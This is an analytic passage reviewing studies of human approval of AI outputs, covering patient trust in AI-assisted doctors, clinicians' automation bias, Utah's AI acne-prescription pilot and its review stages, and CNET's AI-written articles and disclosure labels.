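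Patients at Duke University's health system also preferred wording that put the doctor first. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, asked 1,455 people, nearly all current or former patients, to rate replies to a patient's message. An AI wrote some of the replies and physicians wrote the others, and the researchers varied the stated author independently of the real one. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.30 points higher for the AI's replies, but 0.13 points lower when people were told that the author was an AI instead of a human. Later, 893 of them ranked five ways of disclosing AI use. The most common first choice, picked by 33%, was a statement that "Dr. T." had written the message "with the support of automated tools."

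A doctor who rewrote the whole draft could truthfully use that sentence, but a doctor who only glanced at the draft before sending it might use it too. Not mentioning AI at all could mislead patients more. Patients were about as satisfied with unlabeled messages as with those labeled as written by a human, which suggests they assume their clinician wrote the unlabeled ones. If so, a doctor who sends an AI's draft under her own name gets the same trust as if she had written it herself, however little she checked.

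### Whether the doctor decides first

The kind of help the AI gives also matters. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor, including an emergency and a routine screening. In some versions the AI only highlighted features in images of the retina. In others it also suggested a preliminary diagnosis, and the doctor reviewed it before making the final decision, which is close to a sign-off.

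The first experiment had 489 participants. Their trust in the doctor's decision averaged 5.28 on a seven-point scale without AI and 5.37 when the AI highlighted features. It fell to 5.00 when the AI suggested a diagnosis. Many participants wrote that they feared a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor, and some wanted the doctor to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

The second experiment, with 570 participants, tested that idea. In some versions, doctors looked at the AI's output together with the images. In others, they stated their own assessment before consulting the AI.

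| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decision | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| AI highlighted features, viewed with the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| AI highlighted features, viewed after the doctor's assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis, viewed with the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis, viewed after the doctor's assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

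When an AI suggested a diagnosis, people trusted the doctor less only if the doctor saw the suggestion before forming a view. If the doctor decided first, trust was 0.48 points higher and did not differ significantly from trust in a doctor without AI. People's willingness to follow the advice changed less, and whether the doctor decided before or after seeing the suggestion made no significant difference to it. This may be partly because every imagined visit ended with a worrying result and a recommendation to act, which most people would follow anyway.

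These results may explain some of the inconsistency that Schaffernak and colleagues describe in earlier experiments, some of which found that AI assistance lowered trust while others found no difference. In the 2024 studies of chatbot advice, the AI supposedly wrote the reply itself, the largest role it could have. The advertisements fit this explanation less well, because doctors in them lost trust even when they used AI for administrative work. The German participants were about 25 years old on average, and most were employees studying part-time, so older eye patients might react differently.

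AI can even improve a professional's standing when it checks their work. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 166 people imagine themselves as patients while watching a technician scan a leg for blood clots. Participants rated the technician's expertise higher when an AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician worked alone or asked the AI for help. As in the study of academic advisers, the AI checked the human's work, but this result suggests that patients can welcome AI as a safeguard even if they dislike a doctor relying on it.

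### When agreement is confirmation

Patients who want the doctor to decide first are in effect asking for two opinions, but others believe they already have them. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had consulted AI about their health, and report that participants often treated agreement between the AI and a doctor as "independent confirmation" of the diagnosis. One participant with stomach pain suspected a virus, but both the AI and the doctor blamed recent meals. Because they agreed, the participant accepted the diagnosis more readily and trusted the doctor more.

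In a survey of 546 other users, people who reported more agreement also tended to trust doctors more. The survey was conducted only once, so it cannot show that agreement caused the trust. People who already trust doctors may notice agreement more.

Agreement between an AI and a doctor is good evidence that a diagnosis is right if their opinions are independent. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and the AI and the doctor are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. Both will be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are wrong only about 6% of the time.

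Now suppose the doctor sees the AI's answer first and always adopts it. They agree in every case and are wrong in 20% of them, so their agreement tells the patient nothing. If the doctor adopts the AI's answer half the time and judges independently otherwise, about 14% of the diagnoses they agree on are wrong. A patient who assumes independence would expect fewer than half as many errors. (With more than two possible diagnoses, independent errors would coincide less often, making genuine agreement even stronger evidence.)

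Wrong AI advice can mislead doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians whose own answer had been right resisted incorrect AI advice in only 64.6% of cases. Seeing the AI's answer may still help a doctor make better decisions overall, but a doctor who agrees after seeing it has not given an independent second opinion.

A doctor's opinion may not be independent of an AI's advice even when the doctor doesn't know the patient consulted one. Many of the people Ding and Wang interviewed had hidden their use of AI from their doctor, but the AI had often shaped how they described their symptoms and what they asked. For example, one participant with gum disease learned from an AI that irrigation might be an alternative to having a tooth pulled. The dentist at first recommended extraction, then agreed to irrigation when the patient raised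 it. The dentist may have been right to agree, but the idea had come from the AI through the patient. Even without such influence, the AI and the doctor may both go wrong because the patient forgot to mention the same symptom to each of them.

When a hospital's own AI assists the doctor, patients usually can't tell whether the doctor made a judgment before seeing the AI's. "The AI and your doctor agree" could mean that they reached the same judgment separately or that the doctor repeated the AI's. Having the doctor decide first keeps only that first judgment independent. If the doctor then changes it to match the AI, the agreement is no longer independent, so a patient would need to know whether the doctor's original answer matched. Some people would miss such details even if told. In the second German experiment, the researchers excluded 108 of 850 respondents for misremembering whether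 the doctor had given an assessment before consulting the AI.

### Whether patients follow wrong advice

Most of these experiments did not vary the accuracy of the advice, so they cannot show whether patients trust doctor-approved advice too much or too little. The advertisements and the description of Doctor M contained no medical advice. The imagined eye visits left out what the AI had found and whether it was correct, and the leg scan always ended successfully.

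In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) varied both the accuracy of medical answers and how they were labelled. They took patients' questions from an online health platform, generated answers with GPT-3, an early language model, and had four physicians judge each one. This gave them 30 AI answers of high accuracy and 30 of low accuracy, which they used alongside 30 answers written by doctors on the platform.

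In an experiment with 96 people, participants could hardly tell accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones without labels. They rated the trustworthiness of the accurate answers at 4.26 out of 5 and the inaccurate ones at 4.06. Their stated tendency to follow the advice was 4.00 for accurate answers and 3.85 for inaccurate ones, and this difference was not significant. Patients like these depend on someone else to catch errors and would be unlikely to notice if a reviewer missed one.

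In another experiment, 100 people read answers randomly labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI or a "Doctor assisted by A.I." People trusted accurate AI answers more with the doctor label than with either of the others, but the label had no detectable effect on trust in inaccurate answers. Taken at face value, this is reassuring, because it suggests that a doctor's name adds trust only to accurate advice.

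The evidence for that is weak. With roughly 33 people per label, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on the inaccurate answers, and finding an effect in one set of answers but not the other does not show that the effects differ. "Low accuracy" also covered answers that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate. Most importantly for sign-offs, a doctor "assisted by" AI is a joint author who has not necessarily approved anything, and participants rated the answers but did not act on them.

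None of these experiments, then, measured over-reliance on AI advice that a doctor had approved.

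## Physicians who check AI diagnoses and prescriptions

The value of a doctor's approval depends on how many errors the doctor removes, whatever patients believe about it. Regulators seem to expect doctors to remove many. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone uses them. But in experiments with deliberately wrong AI answers, clinicians have often accepted a third or more of the wrong answers.

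### Why doctors accept wrong answers

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. It has several causes, and they call for different remedies.

A doctor who sees an AI's "normal" result before listening to a patient's heart may then listen mainly for signs that it is normal. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) describe this as anchoring in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The doctor starts from the AI's answer and then looks mainly for evidence that supports it.

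Checking also takes time and usually changes nothing. Suppose an AI is wrong in one case out of 200 and a doctor reviews 20 cases a day. She will encounter an error about once every two working weeks. On the other days she could skim every case without doing any harm, and she has a good reason to if she is behind schedule, but she can't know in advance which days those are.

Some errors would escape a reviewing physician even if she had unlimited time. If the AI's summary of a consultation leaves out the patient's chest pain, a doctor who sees only the summary can reread it many times without finding out. More time per case would help a rushed reviewer, but a doctor needs access to the original conversation to catch this kind of omission.

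Experience only partly protects physicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

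These figures compare the radiologists' scores with good suggestions and with bad ones, so part of the gap may exist because the good ones helped. Without any suggestion, the radiologists would probably have scored somewhere in between.

### An AI that got steadily worse

Schlicker and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice an AI failing. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers call all the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Before starting, the participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in its developers' tests, but the researchers had set its answers to be 90% accurate on the first ten sounds, 60% on the next ten, 50% on the ten after that, and 0% on the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with the picture of a different recording, as a further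 sign that the system had broken down.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% on the first ten sounds to 58.3% on the last ten. Afterward, only six of the 48 reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

The AI was wrong on all of the last ten sounds, and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake participants made on those sounds was an agreement with the AI. Their false-pass rate was therefore about 42%. They would have made some of those mistakes without the AI, but not all. Half the participants classified each sound unaided before seeing the AI's answer, and their unaided accuracy stayed roughly level throughout. Once the AI began to fail, unaided participants did better than those using it.

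The participants also did worse than the AI while it was working well, when accepting all of its first ten answers would have scored 90%. Its last ten answers were all wrong, but the participants caught more than half of those errors, mostly without realizing that the system as a whole had failed.

Some participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, to test a popular remedy for anchoring. A doctor who has already committed to an answer is supposed to treat the AI's as new evidence rather than a starting point. Judging first made no difference overall in this experiment. On the last ten sounds, the participants who judged first ended up with 52.1% right, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that judging first does harm, but a large benefit looks unlikely.

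The researchers recorded participants' first and revised answers, so the cause of the errors is fairly clear. The first answers stayed accurate, and participants lost accuracy when they revised them. The AI was wrong about all of the last ten sounds, so anyone who switched to its answer on those sounds gave up a correct one.

Participants may have switched because they lost confidence in themselves. As the AI got worse, they became less sure of their own first judgments, although these were no less accurate than before, and this confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who disagreed with the AI doubted themselves instead of the AI, perhaps because they had read that it was 96% accurate. If so, an outdated accuracy figure can do harm.

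Judging first may still be useful to the hospital. If it kept doctors' first answers, it could see that doctors were disagreeing with the AI more and more often, a pattern most participants missed in their own cases. Patients tend to trust a diagnosis more if the doctor judged first, but the heart-sound result gives them less reason to, because the doctor may have had the right answer and then dropped it.

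The experiment was artificial in some ways. Participants could not examine a patient or look at other test results, and few medical AIs go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. But a slower or more uneven decline might be even harder to notice, and the participants, unlike many practising physicians, had no other patients waiting.

### Wrong advice from language models

Unlike a heart-sound classifier, which gives a one-word answer, a language model can add a fluent explanation. This might make a wrong diagnosis more convincing, though *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

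Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 68 clinicians 21 short cases apiece, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. The clinicians accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 16% of the right ones.

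From those two rates, we can calculate how much such a clinician's review would reduce errors. If an AI was right 90% of the time, about 6.2% of the recommendations that these clinicians approved would be wrong, compared with 10% before the review. They would also reject nearly 150 of every 900 correct recommendations. A patient who assumed that a clinician's check removes nearly all errors would be badly mistaken.

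These rates may not apply to doctors. Of the 68 participants, 59 were nurses, and the researchers recruited everyone through an online panel without verifying their credentials. The researchers also counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true acceptance rates may have been slightly higher. However, participants had more help than most reviewers get, because they found out after every case whether the recommendation had been right and won or lost points accordingly. They could therefore quickly learn that this AI was often wrong.

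They did have some sense of which advice was bad, trusting the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the right ones on a seven-point scale. But people can accept a recommendation they are uneasy about, and an overseer who sees only the acceptance won't know they were uneasy.

Training doctors to be more skeptical is an obvious response. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of physicians with such training, conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Patel describes the design in the newsletter *AI-Rx*. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to spot their errors. They then diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the physicians the suggestions were all sound, and for the other half the researchers had inserted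 errors into three of the six.

According to Patel, the physicians anchored on the AI's suggestions despite their training. Because everyone in the trial had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the training reduced automation bias, only that it did not eliminate it.

Doctors can also be too skeptical. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes studies in which physicians often dismissed correct AI suggestions in favor of their first impressions, but accepted incorrect ones that matched what they already thought. A doctor who does this adds little information, because she is in effect checking whether the AI agrees with her. General warnings to trust AI less would make her reject more of its correct answers, and might not stop her from accepting wrong answers that match her own view.

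### Reviewing a consultation after it ends

The most encouraging evidence for physician review comes from Google. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) designed a process in which an AI interviews patients but a doctor decides what to tell them.

The AI, called g-AMIE, asks about the patient's symptoms and history in a text conversation. A separate part of the system checks each reply and removes any diagnosis or treatment advice meant for that patient. When g-AMIE has enough information, it ends the conversation, writes a medical note with its proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician opens the case later, when it suits her. Her screen shows the full transcript next to the note and the message, and she can edit both before approving the message. If she thinks the AI's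 conclusions lack support, she can ask for a follow-up consultation instead.

This setup addresses some causes of automation bias. The reviewer isn't keeping a patient waiting, and she can compare the note with what the patient said. But she still sees the AI's diagnosis before forming her own, unless she chooses to read the transcript first.

To test the process, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. g-AMIE and two groups of clinicians interviewed them, all under the same ban on giving advice. One group was made up of primary care physicians with less than five years' experience, and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. More experienced physicians then reviewed the cases, and independent physicians rated the results. g-AMIE's cases scored higher than either group's, both for the proposed diagnoses and plans and for the final decisions after review. The reviews also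 took less time than physicians had spent on full consultations in earlier work.

So an AI and a reviewing physician can reach good decisions together. But this comparison does not measure how many of the AI's errors the physicians corrected. All three groups' cases went through the same kind of review, so the group with the best drafts would have had the best results even if the reviewers had changed nothing. Measuring the reviewers' contribution requires comparing each draft with its approved version and counting the errors the reviewer removed, left in and introduced.

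In one of the paper's cases, the AI's note did not mention that the patient might need to go to hospital, which fell short of the expected standard of care under the study's scoring rules. Omissions like this are easy to miss because every sentence in the note can be true. To find one, the reviewer has to think of what should be there, which is much closer to doing the case herself than to checking someone else's work. The transcript is of limited help because it can't contain the answer to a question that the AI never asked.

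Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimated the clinicians' performance, since it did not reproduce how they normally work. The AI ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is no longer representative of current models. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, which would make the approved messages more reliable, although reviewers who seldom see an error may become less alert to the ones that remain.

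### A hundred acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing how soon a doctor can stop approving an AI's decisions one by one. In a one-year pilot that ends in October 2027, adults in the state can get acne prescriptions without visiting a doctor, through an app made by Nolla Health. The app uses photographs of the patient's face and structured medical information to choose among preapproved treatments. It prescribes only topical treatments and does not handle severe acne.

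ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews and approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterward, every day. After that, physicians check only a sample each week.

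Nolla says that licensed clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. Like any approval rate, this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the clinicians worked. It would be impressive if they chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, but if they saw the AI's choice first, some of the agreement may be automation bias. The remaining recommendations are not necessarily errors, since two doctors can reasonably choose different creams.

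What could the first 100 approvals add? They protect those 100 patients to some extent, and they would quickly expose a common fault. A rare one is another matter. If the AI makes a harmful error in a share r of cases, and the reviewer approves a share f of those errors, then

chance of finding no errors in n cases = [1 − r(1 − f)]ⁿ

The table gives this chance for a perfect reviewer and for one who misses half the errors, roughly the rate in the experiments above.

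| True rate of harmful errors | 100 cases, perfect reviewer | 100 cases, reviewer misses half | 500 cases, perfect reviewer | 500 cases, reviewer misses half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | 8% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 61% | 0.7% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 95% | 61% | 78% |

In the first stage, a perfect reviewer would almost certainly catch an AI that harmed one patient in 20, and the weaker reviewer probably would too. If the AI harmed one in 100, the weaker reviewer would more likely than not approve all 100 prescriptions. If it harmed one in 1,000, either reviewer would probably find nothing wrong, even after 500 cases.

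If a perfect reviewer finds no errors in 100 cases, the app's true error rate is probably below 3%, because at that rate 100 cases would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. If the reviewer misses half the errors, the limit is 6%. An app with a 3% error rate would give 300 bad prescriptions to its first 10,000 patients. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, a perfect reviewer would have to check about 3,000 cases without finding an error, and the weaker reviewer about 6,000.

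Even these numbers are somewhat optimistic, because they hold only if the reviewer is as good at catching rare errors as common ones. Suppose one patient in 300 has a rash that looks like acne in photographs but is something else. There is a 72% chance that none of the first 100 patients has it. If one does, a physician looking at the same photographs may well make the same mistake as the AI.

In the second stage, physicians can still spot an error, but only after the patient has received the prescription. In the third, they will never look at most prescriptions. If they sample one in ten and miss half the errors in the sample, they catch one error in 20 on average. The weekly sample therefore does little for the individual patient and is useful mainly for estimating the error rate and noticing if it rises.

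Whether 100 is reasonable depends partly on how much harm an error could do, and a poorly chosen acne cream rarely does much. An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions, including those of people with several chronic conditions. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, says that physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterward. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the program's immediate suspension despite these reviews.

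Some people think medicine should rely less on case-by-case approval. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarizes a proposal by a scholar named Price for regulators to test how medical AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians, and for experts to audit random samples once it is in use. This approach can test more cases in less time, provided that someone knows the right answers. A developer can run an AI on thousands of past cases before releasing it, but a pilot that needs a doctor's approval for each prescription will take a long time to reach 3,000 prescriptions.

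The physicians in the Utah pilot are not outsiders. Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, is on the team overseeing it. The reviews may still be careful, but a state overseer would learn more from a sample checked by physicians with no ties to the company.

Patients may also take the state's permission as a separate approval. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla, the state grants the company relief from certain rules but explicitly does not endorse or approve its use of AI. Nolla may not imply otherwise in its advertising, though it may make factual statements. But ASCO AI in Oncology wrote that the company had "received regulatory approval," and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reported that it had state authorization. A patient could easily take either phrase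 to mean that the state had checked the prescriptions and found them safe.

### What a signature can cost the doctor

Doctors who approve an AI's output may have to defend it in court. In the United States, they have a legal duty to meet professional standards of care, and an injured patient can sue a doctor who falls short. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* explains that when AI only supports a decision, the law may hold the physician responsible because the physician made the decision and should have verified the AI's output. Hospitals that deploy unsafe tools and companies that develop flawed ones can also be liable, but how to divide the responsibility fairly is unsettled.

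In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American physicians about a hypothetical AI tool that recommends drugs and doses to doctors at a large hospital. The physicians saw ways it could help them and their patients, but said they would avoid using its recommendations if their legal position was unclear. Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is, and doctors might behave differently with a real tool that saved them an hour a day.

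Fear of a lawsuit could make a doctor's approval more informative or just rarer. Suppose approving a wrong recommendation would be 50 times as bad for a doctor as rejecting a right one. It is then in her interest to approve only when the chance of an error is below about 2%. If the AI is right 95% of the time and a careful check lets her sort most of the good recommendations from the bad, she has a strong reason to check, and her approval will be informative. If she cannot tell them apart, her safest course is to reject everything, including the 95% that would have helped her patients.

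The heart-sound participants were often in that second position. Most of them did not notice that the AI was failing, and the threat of a lawsuit would not have made them better at judging heart sounds. It is also unclear whether legal pressure makes doctors more careful in useful ways. Mansi and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether it improves care, while doctors' worries about being sued often raise costs for patients.

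Schlicker and colleagues suggest sharing accountability with hospitals and developers, who can monitor an AI across thousands of patients and notice changes that no single doctor would see. Utah's agreement partly does this. Nolla is fully responsible for monitoring its system and cannot use its terms of service to limit its liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. Nolla therefore has a financial reason to want reviewers who find errors, especially in the later stages, when patients will get prescriptions before a doctor has approved them.

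## News written by AI and approved by an editor

Readers of an AI-written article see only what the editor approved, and they rarely find out which errors the editor missed. Readers of CNET, an American technology news site, were an exception. From November 2022 the site used an AI tool to help write basic explainers about personal finance. In January 2023 its editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, wrote that an editor "with topical expertise" reviewed and fact-checked every CNET article before publication (Roush, 2023, *Why CNET is experimenting with AI to write stories*). CNET corrected more than half of the AI-assisted articles after an audit it announced later that month.

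### What CNET's editors let through

The tool had helped write 77 articles, about 1% of what CNET published in that period, according to CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*. Guglielmo said that editors had produced the outlines, then expanded and edited the AI's drafts. She did not say how many articles needed correcting, but Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* put the number at 41, or 53%. The total may be higher than 77, since The Shortcut's *CNET used AI to write articles for a year and a half* reported that the site's experiment with automated writing had started much earlier.

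The best-known mistake, in an explainer on compound interest, was the statement that a saver who deposited $10,000 at 3% a year would earn $10,300 after one year. The saver would earn only $300, for a balance of $10,300. An editor skimming the sentence could miss the error because $10,300 does belong in the calculation. Gizmodo listed at least five significant errors in the same article, including a wrong figure for the cost of a car loan and a false statement about how often one-year savings certificates compound.

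Other articles had transposed numbers, incomplete company names or vague language. In some, CNET replaced phrases that were "not entirely original." It said either the editor had not used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed the copying.

These numbers give a rough idea of the editors' false-pass rate, the share of faulty drafts they approved with at least one fault remaining. If CNET published every draft and all the faults came from the AI, between 41 and 77 drafts were faulty, so the rate was between 53% and 100%. The true rate would be lower if the editors rejected some faulty drafts or introduced some of the errors themselves. Many of the faults were minor, and Guglielmo said that only a small number of articles needed substantial correction. Without a similar audit of CNET's human-written explainers, nobody can say how much worse the AI-assisted ones were.

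CNET changed its label the same month. The articles had carried the byline "CNET Money Staff," and PBS reported that readers could learn about the AI only by clicking on it. TheWrap's *CNET Removes the Word ‘Staff’ From Bylines of Dozens of AI-Generated Stories* describes how CNET dropped "Staff" from the byline after the website Futurism drew attention to the practice. CNET also moved the disclosure into plain view, so readers now saw that an AI engine had assisted with the story and that the editorial staff had "reviewed, fact-checked and edited" it. The new label was more honest about the AI, but it also made the claim of fact-checking much more prominent before CNET had announced what its audit found.

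### Labels that mention human review

Trusting News, which advises newsrooms, worked with Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota to test how such a claim affects readers' trust. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes two experiments. In the first, 3,995 Americans each read a story from an invented news outlet. Some saw no label, and some saw a label stating that the outlet had used no AI. Others learned that it had used AI, along with up to three details, added in this order: how it had used AI, that a human had reviewed the work, and why it had used AI.

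People had the most confidence in the outlet when they saw no label or a label saying AI was not used. Among those told that AI was used, confidence was higher when the label gave more detail. The loss of trust therefore came from the use of AI, not from the labeling or the detail.

It is less clear how much of the recovery was due to the line about human review. That line always followed an explanation of how the outlet had used AI, and it made the label longer and therefore more noticeable. A sentence of the same length about something else might have reassured people as much.

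Labels with more detail mainly raised confidence among people who already trusted the news. People who distrusted the news in general had equally low confidence whichever AI label they saw. People who knew a lot about how journalists work reacted worst to the mention of AI, but they too regained some confidence when the label explained more.

Trusting News tested labels disclosing AI use on real stories in ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. A journalist had reviewed all the AI-assisted content, and most of the labels mentioned this. Among readers who answered a linked survey, 42% said the label made them less likely to trust the story and 30% said more likely. Yet 47% felt positive about the information in the label and 32% felt negative, which suggests that many readers welcomed the disclosure even though it lowered their trust in the story.

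The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether trust would have fallen further without the mention of review. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to respond, and 30% of respondents thought news organizations should never use AI.

The effects were smaller in the experiments. In the one with the invented outlet, trustworthiness fell slightly when AI had transcribed interviews or analyzed documents. When AI had written a first draft that a human then revised, the use closest to CNET's, the fall was not statistically significant. Trustworthiness also did not fall significantly in the second experiment, in which 2,008 people read real articles from USA TODAY and Swiss Info that AI had summarized or translated. The detailed label those readers saw, which linked to the outlet's AI policy, may explain this result, but so may the familiar brands or the milder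 uses of AI. Only 44% noticed labels that appeared on hover, as CNET's original disclosure did, compared with more than 80% for labels in the sidebar or below the article.

A much smaller study found that detail could lower trust. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, recruited 40 people around a research institute to read short articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. Everyone first read four articles without labels. One group then saw one-line labels on the remaining articles, and the other saw detailed ones. Only the detailed labels mentioned human review. After excluding six people who had overlooked a label, the researchers found the following averages:

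| Label | Trust in the article (out of 15) | Articles whose source readers asked to see | Readers willing to subscribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.26 | 31% | 50% |
| One line | 10.43 | 42% | 44% |
| Detailed | 9.94 | 46% | 28% |

The drop in trust caused by the detailed labels was statistically significant for lifestyle articles but not for political ones, and the drop in subscriptions was significant only when AI had written most of the article.

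The mention of review is probably not what lowered trust, because the detailed labels also described much more use of AI. For a lightly edited article, the one-line label mentioned only "an extra layer to the editing process," while the detailed label listed help with structure, language and fact-checking. Readers could reasonably conclude from the detailed label that AI had done more. The study cannot separate the effects of describing more AI use, giving more detail and mentioning review. The Trusting News experiment had about a hundred times as many participants and a separate step for human review, so it is better evidence that review statements do not themselves lower trust.

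Participants still wanted to know about the review. Of the 34, 22 preferred the detailed labels, and some complained that the one-line versions did not assure them that a human had approved the article. But they had no way to check whether such an assurance was true. The detailed label on the largely AI-written articles stated that human editors had reviewed the final version, but the researchers had used ChatGPT's text unedited, except that they sometimes cut a paragraph to meet the word limit.

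A statement of review might also make people read less carefully. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment with the same design and labels. People looked longer at articles with one-line labels than at articles with detailed labels or none. The researchers suggest that a short label leaves readers with an unanswered question. If a detailed label answers it by mentioning an editor, people may read less carefully even when the editor did little. However, readers who saw detailed labels asked to see sources most often, which seems to count against this explanation, although they usually said they were curious about the topic.

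### Whether review and labels can earn trust

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, thinks newsrooms expect too much of both human review and transparency labels. In *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media*, he argues that tired or hurried journalists will approve AI output because that is easier than checking it. Requiring a person to check everything also limits the speed and scale that make AI attractive.

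Even careful review does little for trust unless readers know about it and believe in it. In a six-country survey that Simon cites, only a third of people thought that journalists always or often checked what generative AI produced. Readers may overlook AI labels, distrust an accurate story because of them, or assume that any story without one is reliable. People's trust in news also depends on politics, familiar brands and their feelings about technology, which a label cannot change. Simon argues that review and labels are worth having but cannot make up for more basic failures.

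Trusting News is more hopeful that describing human involvement can build trust. In its earlier research, 94% of people wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI, and 91.5% said it was very important to know whether and how a human was involved and reviewed the content. Trusting News' *Emphasize human involvement to build trust with your use of AI* therefore recommends that newsrooms describe the human review in their labels. The *Los Angeles Times* added AI-written counterpoints to opinion pieces and disclosed that journalists did not review them before publication. Trusting News warns that this can make the public more skeptical, but the disclosure was useful to readers deciding how far to rely on the counterpoints.

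The experiments modestly support Trusting News's advice, since readers who trust the news seem to find a fuller label reassuring. But Simon's point about belief is harder to answer, because a newsroom that checks carefully uses much the same words as CNET did. Readers cannot tell the two apart, and those who doubt that journalists check will trust neither much. More specific labels could help a little. *Express*, a German tabloid that Simon describes, publishes AI-generated articles under the invented byline Klara Indernach (KI is the German abbreviation for AI) and names the editor responsible for checking each one. That gives the editor a personal stake in the article, and regular readers could in principle learn whose articles later need correcting.

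### When checking is cheap

Simon's objection about speed depends on how long a proper check takes, and in some newsrooms it takes very little time. For *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) asked three Norwegian news organizations how long their checks take. None had measured the time, so his figures are editors' estimates. Trattner directs a research center that two of the organizations help to fund, and he is preparing a grant application with the third.

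At the regional daily *Bergens Tidende*, reporters write 15 to 20 stories a day. The paper does not currently allow AI to write them, but AI produces a short version of each finished story, which the reporter checks before an editor looks at it. The paper's development editor estimates that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, while writing the short version by hand would take three to five minutes. For 20 stories, that is at most about 40 minutes of checking, compared with 60 to 100 minutes of writing. The editor needs another minute or two per story, but would presumably check a hand-written version too.

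The reporter can check the summary quickly because they already know what it should contain. About one in ten summaries needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the AI has left out what the reporter considers the main point. An editor who had read only the summary might never notice that omission.

This approval means only that the summary matches the story, which may be less than readers assume. Any mistake in the reporter's own work will carry over into the summary. The newspaper says that, as far as it knows, it has never published a critical mistake in this way. That is encouraging, but it would not know about errors that nobody noticed.

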